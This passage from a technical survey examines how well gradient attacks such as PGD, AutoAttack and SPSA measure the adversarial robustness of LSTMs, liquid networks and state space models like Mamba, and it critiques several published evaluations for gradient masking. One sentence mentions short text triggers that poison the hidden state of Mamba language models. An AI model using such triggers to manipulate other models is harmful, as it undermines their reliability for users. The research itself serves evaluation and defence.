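By contrast, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested PGD and FGSM on network traffic and found PGD stronger against its neural networks, including an LSTM. At ε = 0.01, PGD left the LSTM with 68.6% accuracy, lower than under FGSM.

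### LSTMs compared with convolutional networks and transformers

The GENADA benchmark of Baronov and colleagues contains a clearer case of a failed iterative attack. They attacked an LSTM, a convolutional network (ResCNN) and a transformer (PatchTST) on three two-class time-series datasets, with budgets between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. Two of the four attacks were FGSM and its iterated form, which took ten steps. The other two used a trained generator network to produce the perturbation, either at once or over several steps. The table gives the share of all predictions that changed, and its last column gives the highest share for any of the four attacks.

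| Data set | Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
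| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

On PowerCons, iterated FGSM changed 11.3% of the LSTM's predictions, a single FGSM step changed three times as many, and the iterative generator changed six times as many. The iterated FGSM result alone would suggest that the network is robust. If all three attacks used the same perturbation budget, iterated FGSM missed at least five sixths of the predictions it could have changed.

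The cause might be saturated units or a poor step size. The generator also learned from the LSTM's gradients, but across the whole training set, so it could learn a useful direction from series with informative gradients and apply it to series whose own gradients are misleading.

The choice of attack also reverses the networks' robustness ranking. Under FGSM, ResCNN looks by far the most robust on GunPoint, with 6.4% of its predictions changed against 53.3% for the LSTM. Under the iterated attack it is the least robust, with 98.9% changed against 82.0% for the LSTM.

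Judged by the highest figure, the LSTM is the hardest to fool on GunPoint and Strawberry and ties with PatchTST on PowerCons. This is some evidence for gated networks, but the PowerCons result shows that a gradient attack can fail badly on an LSTM. A longer search with several restarts might remove the LSTM's advantage. The measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to the right one, so differences in accuracy on unaltered series could affect it.

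The benchmark also includes an attention-based recurrent network, which weights the states at different time steps when it forms its output. The benchmark uses this network only to generate perturbations, so it does not measure how easily an attack would fool the network itself. The network's perturbations were more effective than an LSTM's but less effective than PatchTST's.

#### Does depth help?

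Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked "short" and "long" versions of the same gated designs, with two and four recurrent layers respectively. Both versions read windows of 40 messages from a vehicle's internal network, predict the next message, and raise an alarm when the real one differs too much from the prediction.

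On one type of anomaly, DeepFool and an iterative ℓ2 gradient attack each suppressed about two thirds of the short LSTM's detections and about 70% of the long LSTM's, so the extra layers gave no visible protection. The long LSTM had also detected fewer of these anomalies before the attacks, so its final detection rate was lower.

The two algorithms did almost equally well, which is not surprising because both stopped at the first success and had no limit on the total perturbation apart from the valid range of values. Their success rates therefore depend mainly on the number of iterations and on how the attacks handled rounding, since the altered values had to be whole numbers. These rates can't be compared with success rates at a fixed ε.

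### Liquid time-constant and closed-form networks

In a liquid time-constant (LTC) network, the input changes how fast each neuron responds. Hasani and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, describe the state x of a neuron by

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

where τ and A are learned constants and f is a small neural network that takes the current input and states. The factor 1/τ + f is the rate at which the neuron forgets, so its effective time constant is 1 / (1/τ + f). Mamba's input-dependent step size has a similar effect.

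Suppose τ = 10 and A = 1. With f = 0.1, the time constant is 5 and the state settles at 0.5. If a perturbation raises f to 0.2, the time constant falls to 3.3 and the state settles at 0.67. If it lowers f to 0.05, the time constant rises to 6.7 and the state settles at 0.33. So f controls both how much the neuron forgets and how strongly the input drives it, much like the update gate of a GRU. An unusual input that raises f therefore overwrites the memory.

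In the talk *Liquid Neural Networks*, Hasani (2021) describes the behaviour of LTC networks as stable and bounded. The bound follows from the rate of change when f lies between 0 and 1 and A is positive. At x = 0 the rate is f · A, which can't be negative, and at x = A it is −A/τ, which is negative, so a state that starts between 0 and A stays there.

A bounded state can still be very sensitive to small changes. If f depended only on the input, any difference between two states would shrink at a rate of at least 1/τ, but f also depends on the states. In the neuron above, suppose f = σ(8x − 4). Near x = 0.5, decay shrinks a small difference between states at a rate of 0.6, while feedback through f amplifies it at a rate of 1, so the difference grows at a rate of 0.4. An attacker could use that growth to move the state a long way within its bounds.

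Closed-form continuous-time (CfC) networks replace the solver with a formula that approximates the LTC equation. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, give it as

x(t) = σ(−f · t) · g + (1 − σ(−f · t)) · h

Here f, g and h are small neural networks, and t is the time since the last observation. If f is positive, the sigmoid gate moves the state from g towards h as time passes. According to *MTLiquid* (2026), dropping the solver makes the network about ten times as fast as an LTC network. Dropping the solver also makes the network easier to attack correctly, because backpropagation gives exact gradients, with no adaptive solver to mask them.

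The gate makes a CfC network's sensitivity depend on the gaps between observations. If f rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the gate moves from 0.52 to 0.48 after a gap of 1, but from 0.88 to 0.12 after a gap of 20. If f is 0.5 and the gap is 20, the gate is almost exactly zero and its gradient nearly vanishes. With irregular sampling, a tiny perturbation can therefore have a large effect at one step, while PGD gets almost no gradient through the gate at a neighboring step.

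No researchers appear to have published PGD or DeepFool success rates for LTC or CfC networks. Claims that liquid networks are robust mostly concern noise, missing data or unfamiliar surroundings. Zong and colleagues, for example, credit the adaptive time constants with the robustness that others have reported on changing data. An attacker searches for inputs on which that adaptation fails, so average performance under noise is weak evidence of robustness to attack.

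### Adversarial training of liquid networks

The closest work on adversarial inputs is a workshop paper by Li, Lechner and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Training in Continuous-Time Models and Irregularly Sampled Time-Series*. In its experiments, continuous-time models tended to outperform discrete ones after ordinary training, especially on irregularly sampled data, but this advantage disappeared almost entirely after adversarial training. In a project description with the same title, Li lists the models as an LSTM, a standard LTC network and several adversarially trained LTC networks. The models forecast series with regular or irregular sampling, with or without adversarial perturbations.

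Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may interfere with the continuous-time representation. One plausible mechanism is that the networks learned to rely less on the time stamps, because the training methods perturbed the timing of the observations as well as the data and the model's weights. Continuous-time models get their advantage on irregular data from the time stamps. Training one group of networks with perturbed values and another with perturbed times would test this explanation.

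According to the project description, which is more positive, the training improved LTC networks and made them less vulnerable. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can make a model more robust and still remove its lead over a simpler one. But if adversarial training removes the lead, a liquid network's advantage on clean data is a poor reason to expect an advantage under attack.

### Missing time steps

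Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, compared CfC networks with LSTMs by training them on complete data and then removing random parts of the input. One task used recordings of handwritten digits from a camera that registers changes in brightness, with each recording divided into ten time slices. The other used drawings stored as sequences of pen strokes. Each accuracy comes from a single training run.

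| Share removed | LSTM, digits | CfC, digits | LSTM, drawings | CfC, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 91.8% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 71.7% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| 70% | 36.5% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 22.5% |

Thu and colleagues conclude that the CfC network is significantly more robust. With 30% of the input missing, it leads by 14 points on the digits, but the LSTM leads by 5.5 points on the drawings. Each network had only one run, so it is unclear how much of either gap would remain after retraining.

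The digits are also a small test of the idea that gates close on odd inputs. An LSTM that kept its memory unchanged through odd inputs, such as blank slices in the middle of a recording, should lose little, but the LSTM lost 21 points. Part of the loss may come from the final layer, which averages the network's output over all ten slices, including the blank ones.

Thu and colleagues attribute the CfC network's lead to its treatment of missing data as a gap in a continuous process. This explanation works only if the network receives the longer time intervals between the remaining slices. If the blank slices stay in the sequence at their usual intervals, as the word "masked" suggests, the time gate receives no longer interval and something else must explain the lead.

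Removing slices at random measures average accuracy, not accuracy under the worst-case removal. There are 120 ways to remove three slices out of ten. If, for every digit, 10 of these combinations caused a misclassification, the average accuracy would be 91.7%, almost exactly the CfC network's figure, yet an attacker who could choose the slices would fool the network on every digit. An evaluator could find the worst case by trying all 120 combinations on each digit, which needs no gradients and takes less computation than a long PGD run.

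## State space models under attack

Mamba lets the input control how fast its state decays, as a liquid network does, while S4 and most other state space models have a fixed decay rate. Qi and colleagues tested both kinds with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of four gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The two sets of results often differed so widely that they are as informative about PGD as about the models.

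### How five designs differ for an attacker

S4 runs the same linear recurrence separately on each channel (one of the 128 values that the network holds per pixel), and a linear layer then mixes the channels. DSS simplifies S4 by making the state matrix diagonal, so each part of the state fades at its own rate. S5 mixes the channels inside the recurrence, so Qi and colleagues built their S5 network without linear layers or activation functions between recurrences. This leaves the network linear apart from its normalisation steps.

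Mega and Mamba respond to the input less predictably than S4. Mega computes a moving average and then applies attention, which lets each step draw directly on other steps with weights that depend on the input. If Mamba's input-dependent B and C are both proportional to the input x, the immediate output CBx is proportional to x³, so raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises it by 33%, compared with 10% in S4. Near x = 0 the curve is almost flat, so a weakness there can be missed because the gradient is small, as can happen when an LSTM's gate is closed. Gradients are therefore a more reliable guide in an S4 layer than in a Mamba or attention layer.

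All five networks average their outputs over the whole sequence before classifying it, and this affects which pixels are most useful to attack. In a single layer where an input's effect is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the last pixel affects only its own output, with a weight of 1, while the first pixel also affects all the later outputs, with a total weight of 10. Averaging therefore makes the last pixel the least useful one to attack, although it would be the most useful if the network classified from the final state.

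### Mamba's lead on digits

The networks read MNIST digits as 784 single pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs as 1,024 pixels with three colour values each. PGD took 10 steps under an ℓ∞ budget, with steps of 0.04 and ε = 0.3 on digits, and steps of 0.007 and ε = 0.031 on photographs. After ordinary training on digits, the accuracies were:

| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 99.16% | 4.57% | 0.07% |
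| DSS | 99.38% | 7.34% | 0.23% |
| S5 | 98.98% | 3.66% | 0.29% |
| Mega | 99.34% | 9.54% | 0.25% |
| Mamba | 98.93% | 25.53% | 0.09% |

PGD overstates Mamba's robustness. Under PGD, Mamba looks several times as robust as S4, and Qi and colleagues suggest that input-dependent parameters and attention help a model adapt to adversarial inputs. But PGD fooled Mamba on only 74% of digits, while AutoAttack found perturbations that fooled it on at least 99.9% at the same budget.

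Qi and colleagues' selection method also raises the reported PGD accuracies, because for each design they report the training epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD on the test digits. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD had fallen to 0.44% for S5 and 19.35% for Mamba, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% for all five designs.

### When accuracy rises under attack

Qi and colleagues then trained the networks on attacked digits in two ways. PGD-based adversarial training attacks each training image and trains the network to classify the altered version. TRADES also trains on the unaltered image and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two versions.

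| Model | PGD training: no attack | PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: no attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 53.26% | 99.92% | 0.26% | 99.29% | 99.11% | 89.01% |
| DSS | 59.87% | 99.95% | 0.62% | 99.21% | 98.97% | 89.46% |
| S5 | 96.95% | 99.92% | 0.65% | 98.95% | 98.17% | 81.15% |
| Mega | 42.13% | 99.95% | 0.79% | 99.24% | 99.05% | 11.09% |
| Mamba | 37.18% | 99.87% | 0.53% | 98.84% | 98.86% | 53.03% |

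After PGD training, S4 classified 53.26% of the unaltered digits correctly and 99.92% of the attacked ones. Accuracy under a true worst-case attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to change nothing, so these two figures are enough to reject the PGD result as a measure of worst-case accuracy. PGD must have turned wrong answers into right ones on at least 46.66% of the test digits. If the evaluation had counted a digit as fooled whenever S4 misclassified any image in the PGD run, including the unaltered one, S4 could have scored at most 53.26%.

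By the last epoch of PGD training on MNIST, Mamba classified 99.81% of the attacked digits correctly but only 9.76% of the unaltered ones, about chance. One plausible explanation is that a network trained only on attacked images learns to read the perturbation instead of the digit. PGD uses the true label to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken, so the pattern of changes can contain information about the label. Qi and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that MNIST images contain so little information that PGD training fits spurious features and overfits to PGD itself.

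TRADES prevents this because the network must also classify the unaltered digits. S4 and DSS then kept about 89% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to what the image network of Mądry and colleagues kept under their strongest PGD at the same budget. The five designs' scores under PGD are still too close to tell them apart, all between 98% and 99.2%, but under AutoAttack Mamba kept 53% and Mega 11%. The gap between the two tests is largest for the two designs with input-dependent weights, whose gradients one would expect to be less reliable.

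Every design trained with YOPO, a faster training method, had exactly 11.35% accuracy with and without an attack. The test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so these networks probably answered "1" every time, which alone would explain the attacks' 0% success rate.

### Colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, the budget is about a tenth as large, and PGD's errors are smaller but still change the ranking. The AutoAttack success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that the attack never made a wrong prediction correct.

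| Model | Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | PGD | 64.67% | 36.19% | 30.90% | 52% |
| DSS | PGD | 64.92% | 37.31% | 31.65% | 51% |
| S5 | PGD | 53.93% | 31.49% | 28.89% | 46% |
| Mega | PGD | 72.54% | 40.53% | 25.79% | 64% |
| Mamba | PGD | 58.69% | 35.98% | 33.07% | 44% |
| S4 | TRADES | 63.91% | 36.00% | 30.55% | 52% |
| DSS | TRADES | 65.08% | 37.44% | 32.55% | 50% |
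| S5 | TRADES | 57.68% | 31.34% | 26.56% | 54% |
| Mega | TRADES | 71.01% | 43.65% | 37.50% | 47% |
| Mamba | TRADES | 60.93% | 34.84% | 29.87% | 51% |

After PGD training, Mega ranks first in accuracy under PGD but last under AutoAttack, while Mamba moves from fourth to first. Qi and colleagues write that Mega has the highest accuracy under both attacks after adversarial training, but of these two training methods, this is true only of TRADES. They also conclude that input-dependent parameters don't help in adversarial training. The PGD results support this, but under AutoAttack, whether the parameters help depends on the training method, and the differences between S4, DSS and Mamba are never more than about three points, so a second training run could change their order.

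Adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of every design. S4 lost about 14 points under PGD training and 15 under TRADES, and S5 lost 16 under PGD training. Mega lost the least, 7 to 8 points, which is better evidence that attention helps than its robust accuracy is.

### Which gradients mislead the attacker?

Experiments on VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, suggest where PGD goes wrong. VMamba divides an image into patches and scans them along four paths. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked VMamba and Swin, a transformer for images, with 5 steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255. They then repeated the attack on VMamba while blocking the gradient through one parameter at a time. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

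| Model size | Swin, full gradient | VMamba, full gradient | VMamba, gradient through Δ blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Small | 18.3% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Base | 21.6% | 33.8% | 23.2% |

Blocking the gradient through B weakened the attack, as expected, and raised the small model's accuracy to 45.6%. But in the two larger models, blocking the gradient through Δ, the step size, made the attack stronger, so that gradient had evidently pointed PGD in a bad direction. Du and colleagues interpret this as a defensive capability of Δ, but it protects the model only from an attacker who uses the full gradient. The base model's robust accuracy is at most 23.2%, which reduces its lead over Swin from 12.2 points to 1.6. Swin might also lose accuracy under a better attack.

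Blocking the gradient through A changed nothing, because A is the same for every image and a change to the image can't act through it. This explanation is simpler than Du and colleagues' conclusion that PGD has trouble estimating the gradient.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) used a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under FGSM, the tiny VMamba kept 42.9% accuracy and the tiny Swin 28.9%, but at the base size Swin kept 54.8% and VMamba 51.2%. Twenty steps of PGD reduced every model's accuracy almost to zero. After fine-tuning with TRADES, the Mamba-based model was the most robust on large photographs, but a plain vision transformer did better on CIFAR-10. Neither state space models nor transformers were consistently more robust in these experiments.

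*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which short text triggers overwrite the hidden state of Mamba language models. These triggers have much less effect on transformers. There seem to be no published PGD results for xLSTM or RWKV, two other recent recurrent designs.

### How far can a perturbation spread?

Qi and colleagues also bound the output error that a perturbation causes in one state space layer. If y is the original output sequence and y′ the perturbed one, then

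μ² c₁ S_min ≤ E‖y′ − y‖² ≤ c₂ M S_max

Here μ is the average perturbation per step, M limits its mean square, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. S_min and S_max are sums of (C̄B̄)² over all steps, weighted by products of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Ā, respectively. Qi and colleagues argue that, for fixed matrices, the lower bound rises with sequence length. Adversarial training can't reduce the error below this bound, which would explain why models without attention gain so little from such training.

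This argument is weak because the lower bound depends on the average perturbation, μ. If an attacker raises half the pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount, μ = 0 and the bound is zero. Training can also reduce the bound by changing the matrices, which are fixed only once training ends. This reduction has a limit, as it does in every architecture, because a network that doesn't respond to perturbations at all also doesn't respond to the signal.

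For Mamba, Qi and colleagues warn of an "error explosion". They argue that B̄ grows without limit as Δt approaches zero, because its formula contains the inverse of Δt·A:

B̄ = (Δt A)⁻¹ (exp(Δt A) − I) Δt B

However, the middle factor shrinks at the same rate as the inverse grows. With A = −1 and B = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−Δt), which is 0.095 for Δt = 0.1 and 0.010 for Δt = 0.01, so the input has almost no effect when the step size is tiny. B and C could still become large for some inputs, but the networks limit this by normalising the values passed between layers. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) proves a bound on how much perturbed inputs can affect a selective model like Mamba if its diagonal matrix A has only negative entries.

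Qi and colleagues compared models' internal values for clean and attacked photographs before and after each component. After TRADES training, the difference grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's state space component, far more than in the other designs. Yet Mamba's accuracy under AutoAttack was within a percentage point of S4's after the same training. Amplification in one component therefore predicts robustness poorly, because other components can shrink the difference again.

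#### What attention adds

After PGD training, attention removed more than 90% of the difference between clean and attacked inputs on training photographs, but only about 60% on test photographs. Qi and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to this gap. In robust overfitting, a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. Mega's accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5% in epoch 39 of 180 and fell to 30.7% by the end.

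Under AutoAttack, however, the same two versions of Mega scored 25.8% and 25.3%, so Mega never had most of the robustness it seemed to lose. It did lose robustness on Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs the networks read as 4,096 pixels. There, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 5.9% to 1.1%.

To get the benefit of attention more cheaply, Qi and colleagues let the model rescale each output y_k of the state space component:

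y_k ← σ(L₁ y_k) ⊙ y_k + σ(L₂ y_k)

L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps, σ is an activation function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, this change raised the accuracy of DSS under AutoAttack from 32.6% to 37.6% after TRADES training, level with Mega. After PGD training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%. Testing with PGD alone would have shown only the improvement. Versions with sigmoid or tanh, whose outputs are bounded, improved both figures.

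#### Setting a limit in advance

For a linear model with fixed matrices, the worst case is easy to calculate. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, considers a classifier h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t in which the attacker can change every input value by up to δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ the same for B. If ‖A‖ < 1, no entry of the state can ever shift by more than

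δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

In the three-step model, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, this limit is 2δ. Thapliyal added a training penalty that pushes ‖A‖ below 1. On a data set of toxic comments, this raised the share of certified answers, which no perturbation of the permitted size could change, from 41% to 59%.

Thapliyal calls ‖A‖ = 1 the exact threshold for certification, but the condition is only sufficient. The matrix

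A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]

has ‖A‖ = 2.5, and yet a perturbation of δ at every step, added directly to both units, can shift the second unit by at most 2δ and the first by at most 10δ, however long the sequence is.

State space models used in practice stack several layers with nonlinear functions in between. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) construct the matrices of such a stack so that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network stays within a limit chosen in advance. When they set the limit to 1 and searched for the most sensitive inputs and weights, they found sensitivities between 0.996 and 1.000, so the limit is almost exact for the family of networks as a whole. A network needs a larger constant to imitate a system with longer memory, about 1/(1 − α) if the system retains a share α of its state at each step. That is 2 for α = 0.5 and 10 for α = 0.9. Yoshino and colleagues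 did not attack their networks, and the method covers only fixed matrices, so it doesn't apply to Mamba.

### When the output is a number

A forecasting model has no decision boundary, so a perturbation can only make its forecast more or less wrong. Evaluators therefore report the forecast error with and without an attack. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), PGD raised an LSTM's error from 12.90% to 15.30% of the wind farms' capacity. The study scores targeted attacks separately because, when the attacker wants a particular false forecast, the distance between the model's forecast and that target also matters.

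*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* tests Spacetime, a state space model that predicted a customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the past 84 hours. The study adversarially trained three versions, each with a different limit on the attacks, and divided the mean absolute error under attack by the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. The last column of the table gives only the error that the attack added, divided by the same norm.

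| Limit on the attacks | Error without attack | Perturbation norm | Error under attack | Error per unit of norm | Added error per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast error | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation size | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The study concludes that the first version is the most robust, based on error per unit of perturbation norm. This measure includes the error of about 46 that the forecasts already had without an attack, and dividing that error by the norm penalises the versions that received smaller perturbations. Counting only the error added by the attack reverses the ranking. With 50 test cases per version, the remaining differences are too small to say which is best.

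#### Longer inputs and longer forecasts

Without its nonlinear parts, Spacetime forecasts by multiplying the input sequence by a matrix H. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1 can then change the forecast by at most the largest singular value of H. Linear algebra also gives the perturbation that causes this maximum change, so no search is necessary.

SpaceTime feeds its own predictions back in to forecast further ahead, so an error can grow from one prediction to the next. Suppose a forecaster reads three inputs with h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, predicts h_3 first, and multiplies each prediction by a to get the next one. With a = 0.5, the worst-case change in the predictions is 1.31 over three predictions and 1.32 over twelve. With a = 1.1, it grows from 2.2 to 7.4. Similarly, if the recurrence that reads the inputs is unstable, early inputs dominate and long input sequences become risky.

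In the study's experiments with a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose steadily with both input length and forecast length. This fits the theory only loosely. In the longer-input test, the encoder's recurrence was stable, with its largest eigenvalue between 0.87 and 0.93 in absolute value, so the encoder can't have caused exponential growth. Some of the increase with forecast length also comes from using an ℓ2 measure, because adding predictions can never lower the total.

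#### PGD against an attack without gradients

The study also included an attack that needs no access to the model. It multiplies the whole input sequence by a constant, which scales a nearly linear forecaster's predictions by about the same factor. The table compares mean absolute errors on three public data sets.

| Data set | No attack | PGD | Model-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
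| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

PGD hardly worked on two of the three data sets, which makes the model-free attack look far stronger. PGD left the births forecast almost unchanged and made the river forecast more accurate. An attacker who may leave the input unchanged should never reduce the error. The river result therefore has the same fault as S4's 99.92% on digits, unless the errors with and without the attack come from different test cases. The study claims that the model-free attack causes at least 33% more error than PGD, and notes that this is for PGD with a small step size. On the electricity data, the error from the model-free attack fell within the range that PGD produced with different step sizes. The comparison therefore shows that Spacetime is easy to disturb without gradients, but not that gradients are of little use against it.

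#### A forecaster that ignores its input

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compares Mamba and a transformer on financial data under FGSM. Without an attack, both had a root-mean-square error of 0.043. At ε = 0.1, Mamba's error rose to 0.177 and the transformer's to 0.058. The study does not rank the two by robustness because neither predicted the data with meaningful skill. A model that always forecasts the average would be unaffected by an attack, so the transformer's smaller increase may only mean that it relied less on its input.

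## Checking a low success rate with stronger attacks and certified bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. For example, the Lipschitz RNN's 93.0% accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could cause more errors. A certified bound, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer, gives a lower limit.

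### Why a gradient can mislead

Some networks have gradients that don't help an attacker find adversarial inputs, even when such inputs exist nearby. This is called gradient masking. In sequence models, it can be caused by the saturated tanh units, nearly closed gates and vanishing gradients described earlier.

Randomness has a similar effect. Suppose a recurrent network adds fresh noise to its state on every run, and this noise disturbs an entry of the gradient by ten times the entry's size. A single backward pass gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 400 runs raises this to 98%, so the noise does little to hinder an attacker who can run the extra passes.

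Adaptive solvers can also mask gradients, and the best evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

### PGD against networks with adaptive solvers

Huang and colleagues designed an image network, SONet, from blocks with two groups of units, x and z:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz),  dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

The two groups drive each other with opposite signs. As in the antisymmetric RNN, the linear version without damping rotates the state and preserves its length. A second network, SOBlock, is an ordinary image network that uses such a block only as its first layer. Each block takes its input as a starting state, whereas an RNN receives new inputs at every step.

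Huang and colleagues proved that a small enough change to a block's input keeps its state close to the original path at all times. The theorem does not give a value for "small enough", and it assumes slight damping, which they set to zero by default in the experiments. They trained both networks normally on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and compared them with a residual network trained with TRADES. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031:

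| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network, TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack fooled SOBlock on every photograph, so the network's robust accuracy at this budget is 0%. This version of CW limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm and uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. PGD with 1,000 steps overestimates SOBlock's robust accuracy by 55 points and still makes it look much more robust than the adversarially trained network.

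SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses no backpropagation. It picks a random vector v of +1s and −1s, measures the loss at x + cv and x − cv for a small c, and estimates the gradient as

g ≈ v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

In the three-step model, with gradient (0.25, 0.5, 1), the vector v = (1, −1, 1) gives the estimate (0.75, −0.75, 0.75). This estimate is poor, but the average of the estimates from all eight possible vectors equals the gradient exactly. For a digit of 784 pixels with equally strong gradients, averaging the estimates from 32 random vectors gets about 58% of the signs right, so a sign step has about a sixth of the effect it would have with the exact gradient.

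An attack with such poor information should do worse than PGD, as it does on the TRADES network, where it leaves 66% accuracy and PGD leaves 45%. But on SOBlock it leaves 12% accuracy and PGD leaves 55%, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

#### Fixed and adaptive steps

Huang and colleagues then used different solvers to train larger versions of SOBlock, as well as a standard ODE network without the antisymmetric structure. Euler's method and RK4 both used a fixed step of 1, but RK4 evaluates the rate of change four times per step. Dopri5 adapts its steps to an error tolerance.

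| Network | Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | RK4 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| ODE network | Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE network | RK4 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE network | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
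| ODE network | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

Accuracy fell to 0% in every network with a fixed step but stayed above 0% in every network with an adaptive solver. Two other adaptive solvers gave similar results, between 45% and 60% for SOBlock after 1,000 steps.

Dopri5 computes each step at two levels of accuracy and uses the difference as its error estimate. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the estimate to choose the next step size. Perturbing the input can therefore change the output by changing the step sizes. If backpropagation treats the step sizes as constants, the gradient omits this effect. It also can't capture the jump in the output when a perturbation makes the solver reject a step it would otherwise have accepted.

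A gradient that ignores how the input changes the solver's step lengths can have the wrong sign. Suppose a solver takes two Euler steps of dh/dt = −h, of lengths s and 1 − s, from state x. The output is s(1 − s)x. With x = 1 and s = 0.25, the gradient with s held fixed is 0.19, so raising x should raise the output. But if raising x by 0.01 also shortens the first step by 0.005, the output falls slightly. A strict tolerance should reduce the problem, because the output depends less on the exact step lengths when the steps are smaller.

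Huang and colleagues measured how much the solver's step sizes changed during an attack on the ODE network. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations. At 0.001, it shrank from 0.097 to 0.094, and the solver added an extra step.

Changing step sizes are probably only part of the explanation. If they were the whole explanation, SOBlock's accuracy under PGD should approach 0% as the tolerance becomes strict, but it is still 46% at a tolerance of 0.001. CW also backpropagates through the solver, so its success suggests that the gradients are informative and that cross-entropy is part of the problem. Running PGD with a margin loss would test this. The solver comparison also changes more than one thing, because each row is a separately trained network. In addition, a fixed step of 1 covers the block's whole time interval, which with Euler's method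 makes the block an ordinary residual layer.

#### What this means for recurrent networks

Saturation, vanishing gradients or a flat loss could still explain the accuracy of the Lipschitz, antisymmetric and noisy RNNs under attack, but adaptive step sizes can't, because these models use Euler steps of fixed size.

SOBlock's 0% with fixed steps shows that the antisymmetric structure by itself provided no measurable protection. This is only weak evidence against the recurrent designs, because SOBlock's later layers have no stability constraint and can amplify whatever the first layer passes on. A continuous-time RNN that calls an adaptive solver between irregular observations is more directly at risk, because it may call the solver hundreds of times per sequence and each call can disturb the gradient.

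### Can a looser solver make a network more robust?

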